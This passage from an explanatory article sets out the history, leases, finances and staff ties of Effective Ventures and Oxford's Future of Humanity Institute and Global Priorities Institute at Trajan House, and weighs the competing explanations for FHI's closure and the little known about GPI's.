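# Effective Ventures, Trajan House and the Oxford institutes FHI and GPI

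## The organisations and how they came to share a building

Effective Ventures (EV) is a pair of linked charities, one British and one American, that many effective altruism organisations were legally part of. Effective altruism is a movement and research field whose members look for how to do the most good with given resources and act on what they find. From 2021 EV ran Trajan House, an office building on Mill Street in Oxford, and shared it with two research institutes of the University of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI). FHI closed in April 2024 and GPI in July 2025. EV is handing its projects to independent bodies before it winds down.

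Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since November 2025) was the main funder of all three organisations, and their staff worked on overlapping questions. FHI and GPI were units of the University's Faculty of Philosophy and had to follow its rules on hiring and money, while EV was an independent charity with its own trustees and payroll.

### Two institutes inside the University

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, founded FHI in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned philanthropist. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Tom Ough's history in the magazine *Asterisk*, reports that Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million that year, and that the small part that reached Bostrom paid for a few people for three years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report by Anders Sandberg (2024), counts only three salaried researchers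 besides the director in the early period, including Sandberg. They first worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement, partly under a European Union grant, and later turned to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential) and artificial intelligence.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in 2018, and its researchers came from philosophy, economics and psychology. Its *History of GPI* says it studied the unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, "where good is understood in impartial terms". The history credits no individual founder and mentions the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill as staff. Together they wrote one of the main defences of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Ough calls GPI "less zany than FHI and more academically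 legible".

FHI influenced work on AI risk mainly through two books and a research team. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced a wide readership to the danger of machines far more capable than people. *The Precipice* (2020), by his colleague Toby Ord, discussed that danger alongside climate change and man-made pandemics. Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up the research team, the Governance of AI Program, which became the institute's largest group.

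Neither institute was a legal entity separate from the University. *Trajan House*, an undated notice about the building from the University of Oxford's estates office, describes both as "multidisciplinary research units within the Faculty of Philosophy". The University therefore employed their researchers and received their grants. Sandberg recalls that faculty members from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels and shaped some of its choices. Ough adds that new hires' salaries had to fit Oxford's pay structure, however generous the donor. Even after the funder and the University had both approved a grant, it had to pass through the Faculty's administration before FHI could spend it. In return, the institutes got the Oxford name, which FHI's staff valued, and access to Oxford's doctoral students.

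The Governance of AI Program left the University in 2021, in Sandberg's words "to escape bureaucratic restrictions", and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. By September 2022 EV Ops, the operations team of Effective Ventures, listed the Centre among the organisations it supported.

### A charity that houses other organisations

EV's British charity was originally called the Centre for Effective Altruism. *CEA Disambiguation* (Jeff Kaufman, 2022) explains why it was created. In 2011 effective altruists in Oxford had two main organisations: Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Both wanted to incorporate, so their organisers created one umbrella body to hold them. The filing history in Companies House's *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)* dates the incorporation to 23 February 2012 and shows three early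 directors: Ord, who had co-founded Giving What We Can and also worked at FHI; William Crouch (later William MacAskill); and Nick Beckstead.

The Charity Commission for England and Wales registered the new company as a charity that November. The company's constitution allows any purpose that is charitable in English law, and specifically mentions the effectiveness of charities, the ethics of career choice and the relief of poverty, according to the Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024). This breadth left the trustees free to take in new projects on quite different subjects.

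Effective Ventures took in many projects through fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which a charity employs a project's staff and holds its money, so that the project needs no legal entity of its own. For example, a donor who gives through Giving What We Can's website is legally giving to the charity that hosts it, and Giving What We Can's *Announcement* (2022) warned donors that they might see the host's name when they donated. The host also keeps the accounts and signs the employment contracts, because a project without legal existence cannot sign them. Effective Ventures' *Who we are* lists the operations team's work, which includes budgeting, payroll, visas, legal compliance and office management. The head of the project decides what the project does, within a budget and the authority that the trustees delegate. The trustees answer to the regulator for everything the project does.

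In January 2023, the boards of the Effective Ventures Foundation wrote that a project leader is responsible for mistakes inside the project, but that the board is also responsible "if there's a problem anywhere" in the charity. They said there were two charities because a British donor can claim Gift Aid relief only on a gift to a charity established in the UK, and American tax law has a similar requirement.

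Sponsorship spares a small project a great deal of paperwork, but it also exposes each project to the others' debts and lawsuits, which fall on the charity that holds all their money. Until late 2022 neither charity had a chief executive, and each project leader reported directly to a board. After the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had funded EV, the boards appointed interim chief executives and began to coordinate the projects' legal and financial affairs much more closely. To leave this arrangement, a project has to spin out, which means moving its staff and money into a separate legal entity.

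People disagree about how independent the projects were in the meantime. One reader of Kaufman's post argued that a single board made the decisions, so a complaint about any project was a complaint about EV. Kaufman replied that project heads had roughly the freedom of a chief executive, and that critics should look first to whoever had made the decision. A third participant worried that a board with a dozen projects beneath it may supervise none of them closely. The Charity Commission's findings lend this worry some support. Its investigators found that as the charity's income grew, it had not followed or regularly reviewed its own financial procedures, and that it had no dedicated finance team before 2022.

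### Two meanings of "Centre for Effective Altruism"

The umbrella charity soon also ran conferences, helped local groups and hosted an online forum. These projects grew into something like a separate organisation, which people also called the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). For years, "CEA" could therefore mean either the whole charity or one project inside it. In 2022 the board renamed the charity, and the project kept the name CEA. The boards later compared the change to Google's creation of Alphabet as a parent company.

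| | Name before the change | Name after it |
|---|---|---|
| British charity | Centre for Effective Altruism | Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) |
| American charity | Centre for Effective Altruism USA | Effective Ventures Foundation USA |
| Community-building project | Centre for Effective Altruism | Centre for Effective Altruism |

Companies House issued the certificate for the British charity's new name on 25 August 2022. Most people heard of the change in mid-September, when EV Ops mentioned it in a post about its own rebranding, which is presumably why Kaufman dates it to September. The American charity was still waiting for state approval of its new name in January 2023.

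In older documents, a "CEA" that signs a lease, files accounts or employs people is usually the charity. In the estates notice, for example, the University describes itself as leasing about half of Trajan House and CEA as leasing the rest, and only the charity could have been a party to CEA's lease.

### From Littlegate House to Trajan House

FHI was previously based in Littlegate House on St Ebbe's Street, which housed small University centres. It shared offices there with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, an older institute founded in 2003. Sandberg writes that FHI "incubated" inside and alongside the Uehiro Centre for a long time.

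The charity also started at the Uehiro Centre. Its first registered office was care of Giving What We Can at the Centre's St Ebbe's Street address, which it gave up in February 2013. By the end of 2020 its registered office was Suite 2, Littlegate House. A registered office is only an address for legal post, but FHI's old profile on Idealist, a volunteering and jobs site, confirms that CEA worked there. In the profile, *The Future of Humanity Institute, University of Oxford*, the institute gave its address as Suite 1 of the same building and described itself as "sharing an office" with CEA.

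The same profile mentions the Global Priorities Project, which CEA and FHI ran together to work out how governments should set priorities and handle unprecedented risks from technology. In 2017 the project produced a report on existential risk and diplomacy, following a workshop with Finland's foreign ministry. Despite the similar name, it was a policy project separate from GPI, the academic institute that opened the following year. GPI also had its offices in Littlegate House, so CEA, FHI and GPI were neighbours before any of them moved to Mill Street.

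By then FHI had outgrown its rooms. The success of *Superintelligence* brought in much larger donations, above all from Open Philanthropy, and Bostrom let researchers set up their own groups within the institute. In 2018 FHI added a two-year programme for young researchers and a set of doctoral scholarships. Sandberg writes that staff numbers peaked at around 40 just before the pandemic, in addition to interns, summer fellows and academic visitors. "Desks were crammed into every conceivable space," he writes, and people stood through research meetings. He includes a floorplan from October 2019, labelled "the point of maximal density".

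The University said the institutes were moving because they needed extra space to expand and would be able to collaborate more closely. The first reason proved weak, since Ough found that the new rooms "weren't much more spacious than the last ones", and the Faculty had frozen FHI's hiring in 2020, before the institute moved in.

In the estates notice, the University expected FHI and GPI to move "by the end of November", once builders had refurbished the interior, but gave no year. It almost certainly meant November 2020, because the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2021) states that both institutes completed the move during the financial year from July 2020 to June 2021. The charity changed its own registered office from Littlegate House to Trajan House on 8 January 2021, and Sandberg places FHI's move in 2021. The work therefore probably overran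 a little, with FHI's move complete in the first half of 2021. Hardly anyone was in the building at the time, because the pandemic kept staff at home for longer than most had expected.

When they did come back, the difference in legal status still affected them inside the building. Ough reports that Trajan House had a nap room that University employees, including FHI's researchers, were not allowed to use.

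### The sources and their authors' interests

The strongest evidence about these organisations is company filings, audited accounts and the University's notice. Trustees have a legal duty to get accounts right, and an outside firm audited the 2021 figures. But the trustees wrote the accompanying narrative, which describes institutes where some of them worked: Ord at FHI and MacAskill at GPI. The Charity Commission had no such ties, but its inquiry covered the charity's governance and its conduct around FTX, not the University.

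The two main long accounts of what happened inside FHI are by Sandberg and Ough. Sandberg, who worked at the institute from January 2006, calls his report an "epitaph" and warns that it will be neither unbiased nor complete. Ough is a journalist who interviewed Bostrom and many former staff. He discloses that *Asterisk*, which published his history, takes money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest donor. EV's staff recorded in *The Operations team at CEA transforms* (2022) that the magazine was also one of the charity's fiscally sponsored projects that year. Ough's history therefore does not come from a wholly independent publication, though neither connection makes his reporting wrong, and he includes a good deal that is unflattering to Bostrom.

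EV's boards wrote their January 2023 explanation during a crisis, with two trustees standing aside because of their links to FTX. GPI wrote its own history. The University has said very little publicly. When Ough sent it detailed questions about FHI, it replied with the statement it had already issued on the closure, and the chair of the Faculty declined to comment.

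## What leases, grants and staff records show about their ties

### Premises

The University and Effective Ventures (EV) each leased about half of Trajan House, and the University meant its half for FHI and GPI. Under a split lease like this, neither tenant is the other's landlord. Each pays for its own part and decides who may use it, within the terms agreed with the owner. The University therefore controlled the institutes' rooms, and EV controlled those of its own projects.

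The University of Oxford's maintenance page for the building lists the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) with the two institutes under the Faculty of Philosophy, although the charity was never part of the Faculty. Staff use the page to order repairs and other services, so the entry is good evidence that CEA was in the building, but not of any closer link.

Payments for office space did not follow the split neatly either. The Effective Ventures Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022) states that FHI and GPI had continued to incur costs for "their share of the office space (rent and running costs)". EV charged these costs to money it held for the institutes. The accounts do not show whether EV paid bills for the whole building and recovered the institutes' share, or whether the institutes used some of EV's rooms as well as the University's.

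The charity, then called the Centre for Effective Altruism, also spent £1.9 million on improvements to leased property in the year to June 2021, when FHI and GPI moved in. It spread the cost of such improvements over the life of the lease. By June 2025 it had written off all but £63,746 of the cost of its leasehold improvements, according to the Effective Ventures Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025*.

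The rent on EV's half is harder to work out, because the charity had more than one office and its accounts combine all its leases. EV UK's total lease payments rose from £787,534 in the year to June 2022 to £902,345 two years later. The totals are also hard to interpret, because the note on leases in the 2021 accounts lists £330,927 in payments for the year, while the breakdown of costs lists £760,414 of rent, more than half of it for 80,000 Hours.

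The accounts also show that the rent EV was committed to paying under leases it could not cancel fell from £3.47 million in June 2024 to £55,261 a year later. The trustees explained that EV had transferred one lease during the year and another after the year ended.

### Money

Open Philanthropy helped pay for the shared office from the start, recommending two grants totalling $776,271 to the University and CEA. The money was for a new office that CEA "will share" with FHI, GPI and the Forethought Foundation, a project inside the charity that supports research on global priorities. The future tense shows that the award came before the move, so probably in 2020 or earlier. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements of the proposal. The published figure covers both grants, so it doesn't show how much went to the University and how much to CEA.

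Later grants went to EV for the institutes' benefit. EV kept this money in restricted funds, which a charity may spend only on the purpose the donor chose. It had a main fund for each institute. Both institutes also held reserves at the University, so these funds were not their whole budgets.

| Fund | Year to June | Income (£) | Spending (£) | Transfers (£) | Balance at year end (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
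| FHI | 2021 | 0 | 249,496 | −2,230,484 | −106,080 |
| FHI | 2022 | 299,715 | 843,892 | 0 | −650,257 |
| FHI | 2023 | 1,623,662 | 724,002 | 0 | 249,403 |
| FHI | 2024 | −178,714 | 70,689 | 0 | 0 |
| GPI | 2021 | 0 | 182,340 | −721,892 | −408,685 |
| GPI | 2022 | 0 | 554,937 | 0 | −963,622 |
| GPI | 2023 | 2,067,189 | 1,093,369 | 40,000 | 50,199 |
| GPI | 2024 | 932,564 | 222,589 | 0 | 760,174 |
| GPI | 2025 | −487,802 | 4,213 | 0 | 268,159 |

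The charity could use FHI's fund to pay the institute's costs without giving the university any money. The fund held £2.37 million in June 2020. Over the next year, the charity transferred £2.23 million of this to its general funds, along with £721,892 from GPI's fund. The trustees wrote that the move and refurbishment had cost more than expected and had left both funds in deficit, so the transfers probably paid for much of the building work, which the charity then recorded as its own asset.

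EV continued to charge FHI's office costs to the empty fund. In the year to June 2022 it charged £843,892, more than EV UK paid on all its leases that year, so the charge must have covered more than a share of EV's own rent. Much of it must have been running costs, unless EV was also helping to pay the rent on the University's half.

By June 2022 the two funds had a combined deficit of £1.61 million. A restricted fund goes into deficit when a charity spends more on a purpose than donors have given for it, and the charity's other money has to cover the gap. EV was in effect lending the institutes the cost of their offices until a donor repaid it. The trustees had expected a major donor to repay it by June 2022, but most of the money arrived in the following financial year.

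The repayment for FHI came from Open Philanthropy, which recommended £1.5 million to EV for the institute's office space. The Effective Ventures Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023) shows that FHI's main fund received £1,623,662 that year. Of that, £123,662 exactly matches the amount EV deducted from a separate fund for FHI's Research Scholars programme, so the remaining £1.5 million is almost certainly the Open Philanthropy grant, paid between July 2022 and June 2023.

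About £650,000 of the year's income covered the old deficit, and EV spent £724,002 on new costs, which left £249,403. In the year FHI closed, EV spent another £70,689, and a negative entry under income removed the remaining £178,714. The trustees explained in the 2025 accounts that they record charges for EV's central services as reductions in a fund's income, so the negative entry was probably such a charge.

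The £1.5 million did not have to pass through the Faculty's administration, which handled FHI's University grants. That may have made EV a convenient route, though Open Philanthropy did not give this as a reason.

Open Philanthropy also recommended £2,065,000 to GPI, via EV, for "operational costs". A later notice mentions "our February 2023 support", which is almost certainly this grant, because GPI's fund at EV received £2,067,189 in the year to June 2023. Nearly half of it went to clear the deficit that GPI's office costs had caused. Open Philanthropy had also supported GPI in August 2022, but that money probably went straight to the University, because the fund's income for the year to June 2023 was too small to include a second large grant.

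Open Philanthropy made two more grants to GPI, totalling £2,395,000, according to the later notice. It made them through both EV and the University after February 2023, probably in the year to June 2024. GPI's fund at EV received £932,564 that year, but this is only a rough guide to EV's portion, because it may include other donations and EV may already have deducted its central charges. As with the $776,271 for the new office, the total cannot be divided reliably between EV and the University. The grants that certainly went through EV add up to £3,565,000.

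EV gave the University £171,545 in the year to June 2025, when GPI was still open. The trustees did not name the department that received the money, so it may not have gone to GPI. It cannot have come from GPI's fund, from which EV spent only £4,213 that year.

### People

Toby Ord and William MacAskill are the clearest examples of people who held posts at both Effective Ventures and the Oxford institutes. Ord, of FHI, was a trustee of the charity until 29 July 2022. The charity ran a programme to promote his book *The Precipice* and received the book's royalties, which came to £22,865 in his last full financial year on the board.

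MacAskill, of GPI, was also a trustee and had directed the charity's Forethought project since October 2017. He was still a trustee when GPI's February 2023 grant arrived, and he resigned that September, according to the Effective Ventures Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024*. Neither man received pay or other benefits as a trustee.

Owen Cotton-Barratt was a trustee of the charity in 2021 and left the board in February 2023. Nick Beckstead rejoined the board in July 2021 and resigned in August 2023. The trustee lists do not show whether either man held a post at FHI or GPI.

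The board also had a direct link to EV's main donor, Open Philanthropy. Claire Zabel, a trustee until March 2024, worked there, and Eli Rose, who joined the board that February, still does. In the 2024 accounts the trustees disclosed that both had "significant influence over some of the funding decisions" affecting several EV projects. Open Philanthropy gave EV UK £39 million in the year to June 2023, about 64% of its income from donations and grants. Zabel was therefore working for the donor while she was a trustee of the charity that received the £1.5 million for FHI's offices and the £2,065,000 for GPI. But the disclosure covers only EV's own projects and does not establish that she had any part in deciding those two grants.

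These overlaps gave a few people the chance to share information and to argue for one organisation's interests inside another. Only minutes, letters or testimony could show whether anyone used a seat on EV's board to influence research at FHI or GPI. The grants are weak evidence of such influence because Open Philanthropy gave them for offices and operating costs, not for particular studies.

### One team's path from the University to independence

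The Centre for the Governance of AI had closer ties to EV than FHI or GPI did. The team began at FHI in 2017, left the University in November 2021 and became a joint project of EV's British and American charities, based mainly in the British one. EV was its fiscal sponsor, which involved far more than paying office costs.

The team grew quickly once it was outside the Faculty, which had frozen FHI's hiring. By June 2022 it had recruited researchers, chosen its first fellows and set up a policy team to study how governments and companies could make the arrival of advanced AI go better. The two EV charities had by then received £5.6 million for the Centre and spent about £700,000 of it. The Centre's fellowships later took 39 people a year, and applications for the winter round rose from roughly 300 to more than 1,500.

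The Centre became independent of EV on 15 November 2024, when EV was also handing over its other projects. By June 2025, EV's fund for the Centre was empty. Nothing in EV's accounts suggests that the charity had set out to take the team over from the University.

### An affiliation that outlasted the institute

EV's trustees described FHI and GPI as "affiliated" organisations in every set of accounts from 2021 to 2025. In this case, they used the word for organisations that had a similar mission, shared offices with EV, collaborated with it and sometimes received its grants. EV UK had no legal control over either institute, as it had over its American sister charity. It was that charity's sole member until December 2022, and it combined the two charities' finances in its 2022 accounts.

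The trustees changed their wording as the institutes closed, but not always correctly. In the accounts for the year to June 2023, they wrote that EV shared office space with both institutes. That was accurate for that year, although the Charity Commission's *Accounts and annual returns* shows that the regulator received the document on 26 April 2024, the month FHI closed. A year later the trustees reflected FHI's closure by writing that EV "has also been affiliated" with both and "currently shares office space with GPI".

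In the accounts for the year to June 2025, EV's trustees wrote that "during the year" EV was affiliated with both FHI and GPI and shared premises with them at Trajan House, and that both had "since ceased operations". This is correct for GPI, which closed in July 2025, but cannot be for FHI, which had closed more than two months before the financial year began.

This is most likely a drafting mistake. A trustee signed the report in January 2026, after both institutes had closed, and whoever updated the old paragraph seems to have given them the same closing date. The financial tables support this explanation, since FHI's fund was empty by June 2024 and the table for the following year has no entry for it. The auditors' opinion covered those tables but not the trustees' description of EV's affiliations. The auditors only had to read that description for material errors or inconsistencies,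 and they reported none.

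## What insiders and the university say about the end of FHI and GPI

EV's accounts record that both institutes closed, but not why. Most explanations of FHI's closure come from former staff, in Sandberg's final report and in interviews with Ough. The University has published three sentences on the subject. There is very little explanation of GPI's closure from any source.

Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) retells most of his magazine history of FHI and adds some new testimony. The two share most of their interviews, so their agreement does not make either more reliable.

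### From the freeze to the closure

Several former staff told Ough that relations with the Faculty of Philosophy worsened after Chris Timpson became its chair in 2018. In 2019, FHI staff used a shared document to list everything that might destroy the institute, and voted on one another's ideas. A participant told Ough that many people suggested "administrative headwinds" of some kind, including a hiring freeze.

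Sandberg writes that, starting in 2020, the Faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late that year. The Faculty sometimes allowed exceptions after negotiation. FHI had enough money. Open Philanthropy had given it £13.3 million in 2018, part of what was then the largest donation in the Faculty's history, and much of that grant was never spent.

FHI was unusually vulnerable to a hiring freeze because it employed people on contracts of two or three years. Sandberg explains that dismissing anyone at the University was practically impossible, so short contracts let FHI take a chance on unusual candidates. It offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them. FHI therefore had to recruit constantly, or it would shrink as contracts ended.

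FHI tried to bypass the Faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to press the University's vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received.

In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who had led FHI's Research Scholars Programme, resigned. His letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership, but said he delegated poorly, communicated too little with his staff and put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the University. Cotton-Barratt sent it to Bostrom, FHI's staff and some of the institute's allies. It later reached the Faculty, though not through him. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well meant but "set us back administratively by about a year".

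The AI governance team left that November. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs at FHI and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left in June 2022. By then FHI had no more staff than when she arrived in 2017. The Faculty lent the institute a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of Singh's hours. In the same year FHI lost the ability to update its website, and its seminars became less frequent.

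On 9 January 2023, Bostrom published an email he had sent in 1996 to a mailing list for transhumanists, who want to use technology to radically improve human bodies and lifespans. He had learned that a critic, Émile P. Torres, had found it. In the email Bostrom, then 23, wrote that black people were "more stupid" than white people and that he thought this was true. He also used a racial slur to describe how most people would hear the claim. In an accompanying apology he called the email "disgusting", but said he was not an expert on whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology too.

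The University suspended Bostrom while it and the Faculty investigated. He could not contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. Staff told Ough that the University also refused to discuss the institute's future with them, because that was a matter for the director. So for months nobody at FHI could negotiate for it. In August 2023 a University representative told Bostrom, "We do not consider you to be a racist", and accepted that his apology was sincere. He then returned to work.

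Senior staff looked for ways to save the institute during these years. They considered appointing a chief executive to run it while Bostrom directed the research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, or leaving the University, though staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford name. They also discussed a transfer to the Faculty of Physics. Staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging that plan, but Ough reports no evidence beyond their suspicion.

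In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, according to the closing statement on the Future of Humanity Institute's website. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the institute, told Ough that he learned of the closure in March 2024, when a University IT worker came to his desk in Trajan House and said he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

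### Competing explanations

Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and Bostrom called it "death by bureaucracy" in a statement to the Guardian that the Oxford Times also printed. One of FHI's administrators invented a joke unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, which was what it took to get one small, already approved grant into FHI's account. Jan Kulveit, who led a COVID-19 forecasting project at FHI, told Ough that he was offered philanthropic money to extend the forecasts to the whole world. The grant, which would have paid for outside software engineers among other things, proved too difficult for the University to accept, so the expansion never happened.

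Slow procedures cannot be the whole explanation, because GPI was part of the same Faculty and kept growing. *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022* reports that GPI had 15 full-time researchers by late 2021, about a year into FHI's freeze. The Faculty evidently treated the two institutes differently. Every former FHI employee whom Ough interviewed believed that the restrictions were meant to throttle FHI's work, although they were guessing at the Faculty's motives from what they knew of the effects.

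Other insiders put much of the blame on FHI. Sandberg, who otherwise defends the institute, writes in a section of his report headed "Where we failed" that it did not invest enough in university politics to build a stable relationship with the Faculty. He adds that it made "serious missteps" in communicating with other parts of the University and did not reorganise well as it grew. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior administrator at FHI, wrote on an online forum that during his time the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

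The offences Ough lists are small. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty kept paying the monthly bill. These would normally lead to a reprimand, but they could have used up goodwill that FHI needed later. Bostrom's way of working made the relationship with the Faculty harder to repair. He spent little time dealing with it, and Singh said that she had knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who became a critic of FHI, told Ough that Bostrom's stubbornness suits a philosopher but not necessarily the head of an institute in a politically difficult position.

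Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". This difference grew as FHI became more successful. When money was scarce, its researchers had to write papers that other academics would recognise, but Open Philanthropy's large, flexible grants removed much of that pressure. By then most of FHI's researchers were not philosophers.

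This could also explain why GPI fared better. Its researchers published regularly in journals that philosophers read, such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*. But the Faculty did want credit for FHI's research. In its statement for the 2021 REF, the national assessment of university research, it listed FHI, GPI and the Uehiro Centre among its "major research centres", although a faculty has every reason to present its work favourably in such a document.

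Bostrom told Ough that the University had said it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. Sandberg partly agrees. He says that much of the £13.3 million went unspent because of the freezes and the Faculty's limited capacity for hiring. According to Ough, FHI had also outgrown the Faculty. Lack of capacity is therefore a plausible reason for the freeze in 2020, but a weaker one for closing FHI in 2024, when the institute was far smaller and needed less administration.

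Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty, with entirely different staff. Ough assumes the lab was designed to replace FHI, though he cites no document or official to support this. The announcement suggests the Faculty was willing to house broad research on the future of AI. It doesn't disprove the claim about capacity, because a new lab may bring its own administrators.

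The University has said even less in public. Its spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the University regularly considers how best to organise its research, and that "the decision was made" to close FHI after it had done so. The spokesperson also recognised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field", which researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue. The statement does not explain who made the decision or why, and it does not mention the freeze or the contracts. Timpson declined to be interviewed, so almost everything known about the Faculty's view comes from people who were unhappy with it.

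Some newspapers reported the closure alongside criticism of FHI and its allies. The Guardian called Bostrom an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher" in its headline and recounted scandals in effective altruism in the article, according to Ough. The student newspaper Cherwell headlined its report *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*. Readers could easily conclude that the University had closed FHI to protect its own reputation.

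The dates are evidence against this being the original cause. The freeze began more than two years before Bostrom published the email and about two years before FTX collapsed. Bostrom asked whether the email had affected the decision to close FHI, and he says the University told him it had not. Still, within months of the investigation, the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts, and FHI may have lost support it needed by then because of the controversy. The Faculty has neither confirmed this nor ruled it out.

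The remaining staff and some friends held a wake for FHI in an Oxford pub, where Toby Ord said that its death had been "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Poor relations and different standards for research both fit the timing of the freeze. The email and the FTX scandal came later, so they could only have made things worse. The Faculty has never publicly explained the freeze, so there is no good way to rank the causes.

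### Life in Trajan House and its effect on FHI

Trajan House is a former school overlooking a graveyard, and Bostrom called it "Corpsewatch Manor". Its planners wanted people from the different organisations to meet naturally. Staff missed the huge whiteboards of Littlegate House, where they had worked out ideas together. Sandberg's report includes a photograph of the shared lunch room from September 2021 and one from that October captioned "the FHI nap room". FHI's staff could not use the nap room, apparently because of the regulations.

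FHI did not fully settle in. Boxes stood unopened for months, and senior staff came in less often than before the pandemic. Some research activity continued, including discussions in autumn 2021 with ALLFED, a charity that works on feeding people after a global catastrophe, and the AI Objectives Institute, which Sandberg had helped to start.

The building was livelier in the summer of 2022, when FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was planning to give large sums to projects concerned with the long-term future. Ough writes that it seemed as if every other person in Trajan House was travelling to and from the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was based. Some of FHI's staff joined in, though Ord was apparently reluctant. Hammond remembered the mood as "pretty buoyant".

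Ough thinks that moving into a building with effective altruist organisations may not have helped FHI's relations with the University, and a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told him that the University had "a weird beef" with the movement. But the University itself had leased half of the building for FHI and GPI, and had given closer collaboration as one reason for the move. GPI moved into the same building and kept hiring. The freeze also began before FHI arrived, so sharing the building cannot have caused it.

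Sharing Trajan House probably neither helped nor hurt FHI much. FHI's busiest years were at Littlegate House, but it had worked beside the Centre for Effective Altruism there too. It also moved during a pandemic and under a hiring freeze, and several of its best-known researchers left soon afterwards, so it would be unfair to blame the move for FHI being less active at Trajan House. Sharing the building made lunch and conversation easier, but FHI's neighbours could not give it the permission it needed to hire.

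When FHI closed, Hammond and his colleagues moved out. University staff used their right under the lease to bar the building's other residents from using the empty room.

### The closure of GPI

GPI closed at the end of July 2025, about fifteen months after FHI. In his 2025 book, Ough had cited GPI as an institute that had survived the Faculty's bureaucracy.

There were few public signs of trouble. Eva Vivalt, on leave from the University of Toronto, succeeded the founding director, Hilary Greaves. Vivalt wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was excited to build on Greaves's achievements. David Thorstad, a researcher at GPI for three years, left in August 2023 to become an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University, according to his CV. But he had been on a postdoctoral fellowship, and these normally end with such a move. GPI's researchers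 were still publishing in 2025, when *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection edited by Greaves, Thorstad and Jacob Barrett, came out.

On its closing page, the Global Priorities Institute gives the date of its closure but no reason. It describes seven years of work, including 20 academic workshops and two series of memorial lectures, and hopes that interested researchers will continue to study the same questions. Readers can sign up for news of "any future research endeavours" that continue GPI's mission, which suggests that someone was at least considering a successor.

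Open Philanthropy, GPI's main funder, has not explained the closure either. Its notice of the two later grants to GPI does not mention plans to close. GPI's fund at EV still held money a month before the institute closed, but that fund was only part of its budget, so the balance does not show whether GPI could afford to continue.

*Oxford Philosophy 2026* (2026), the Faculty's annual magazine, opens with a review of the year by the Faculty's chair, Ursula Coope, followed by pages of news. They cover a new building, retirements, appointments and prizes, but not GPI's closure. The omission could be deliberate, or it may only reflect the kind of news the magazine usually prints.

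GPI, its staff, its funders and the University have given no known public explanation for the institute's closure. FHI's history does not explain it, even though the two institutes shared a faculty, a building and a main donor. The known complaints about FHI concern its freeze, its management and its director, and are not evidence about GPI.

### Where the staff went

Most of FHI's senior researchers stayed in related fields. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm, and Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, continued to study AI governance and strategy. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI. Bostrom told Ough that he was "a free man" and had had enough of academia, though he planned to continue his research.

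Ord's position is less clear. Ough's magazine history describes him as working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, which is part of the University. The book places him at Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI and is not affiliated with the University. He may have worked at both. Fin Moorhouse, who had been Ord's research assistant at FHI, also joined Forethought, as did William MacAskill of GPI. Forethought shares its name with the project that MacAskill used to direct inside EV.

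GPI did not publish a list of where its staff went, but it did list where the young economists from its predoctoral programme had gone over the years. Their destinations included Stanford, Chicago, MIT and the London School of Economics, and one stayed at Oxford.

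## What later filings show about Effective Ventures' wind-down and the building

### The decision to break up

In November 2023, EV's trustees decided to spin out every project that EV UK sponsored, take on no new ones and eventually wind the charity down. There is no evidence that this was connected to the Faculty of Philosophy's decision, also in late 2023, not to renew FHI's last contracts.

EV's difficulties began with FTX, which filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. At the time, EV UK held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates. One of its trustees was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, a nonprofit that FTX funded, and another was an unpaid adviser to the foundation's Future Fund. EV UK's trustees reported the matter to the Charity Commission on 19 November, and the Commission opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December.

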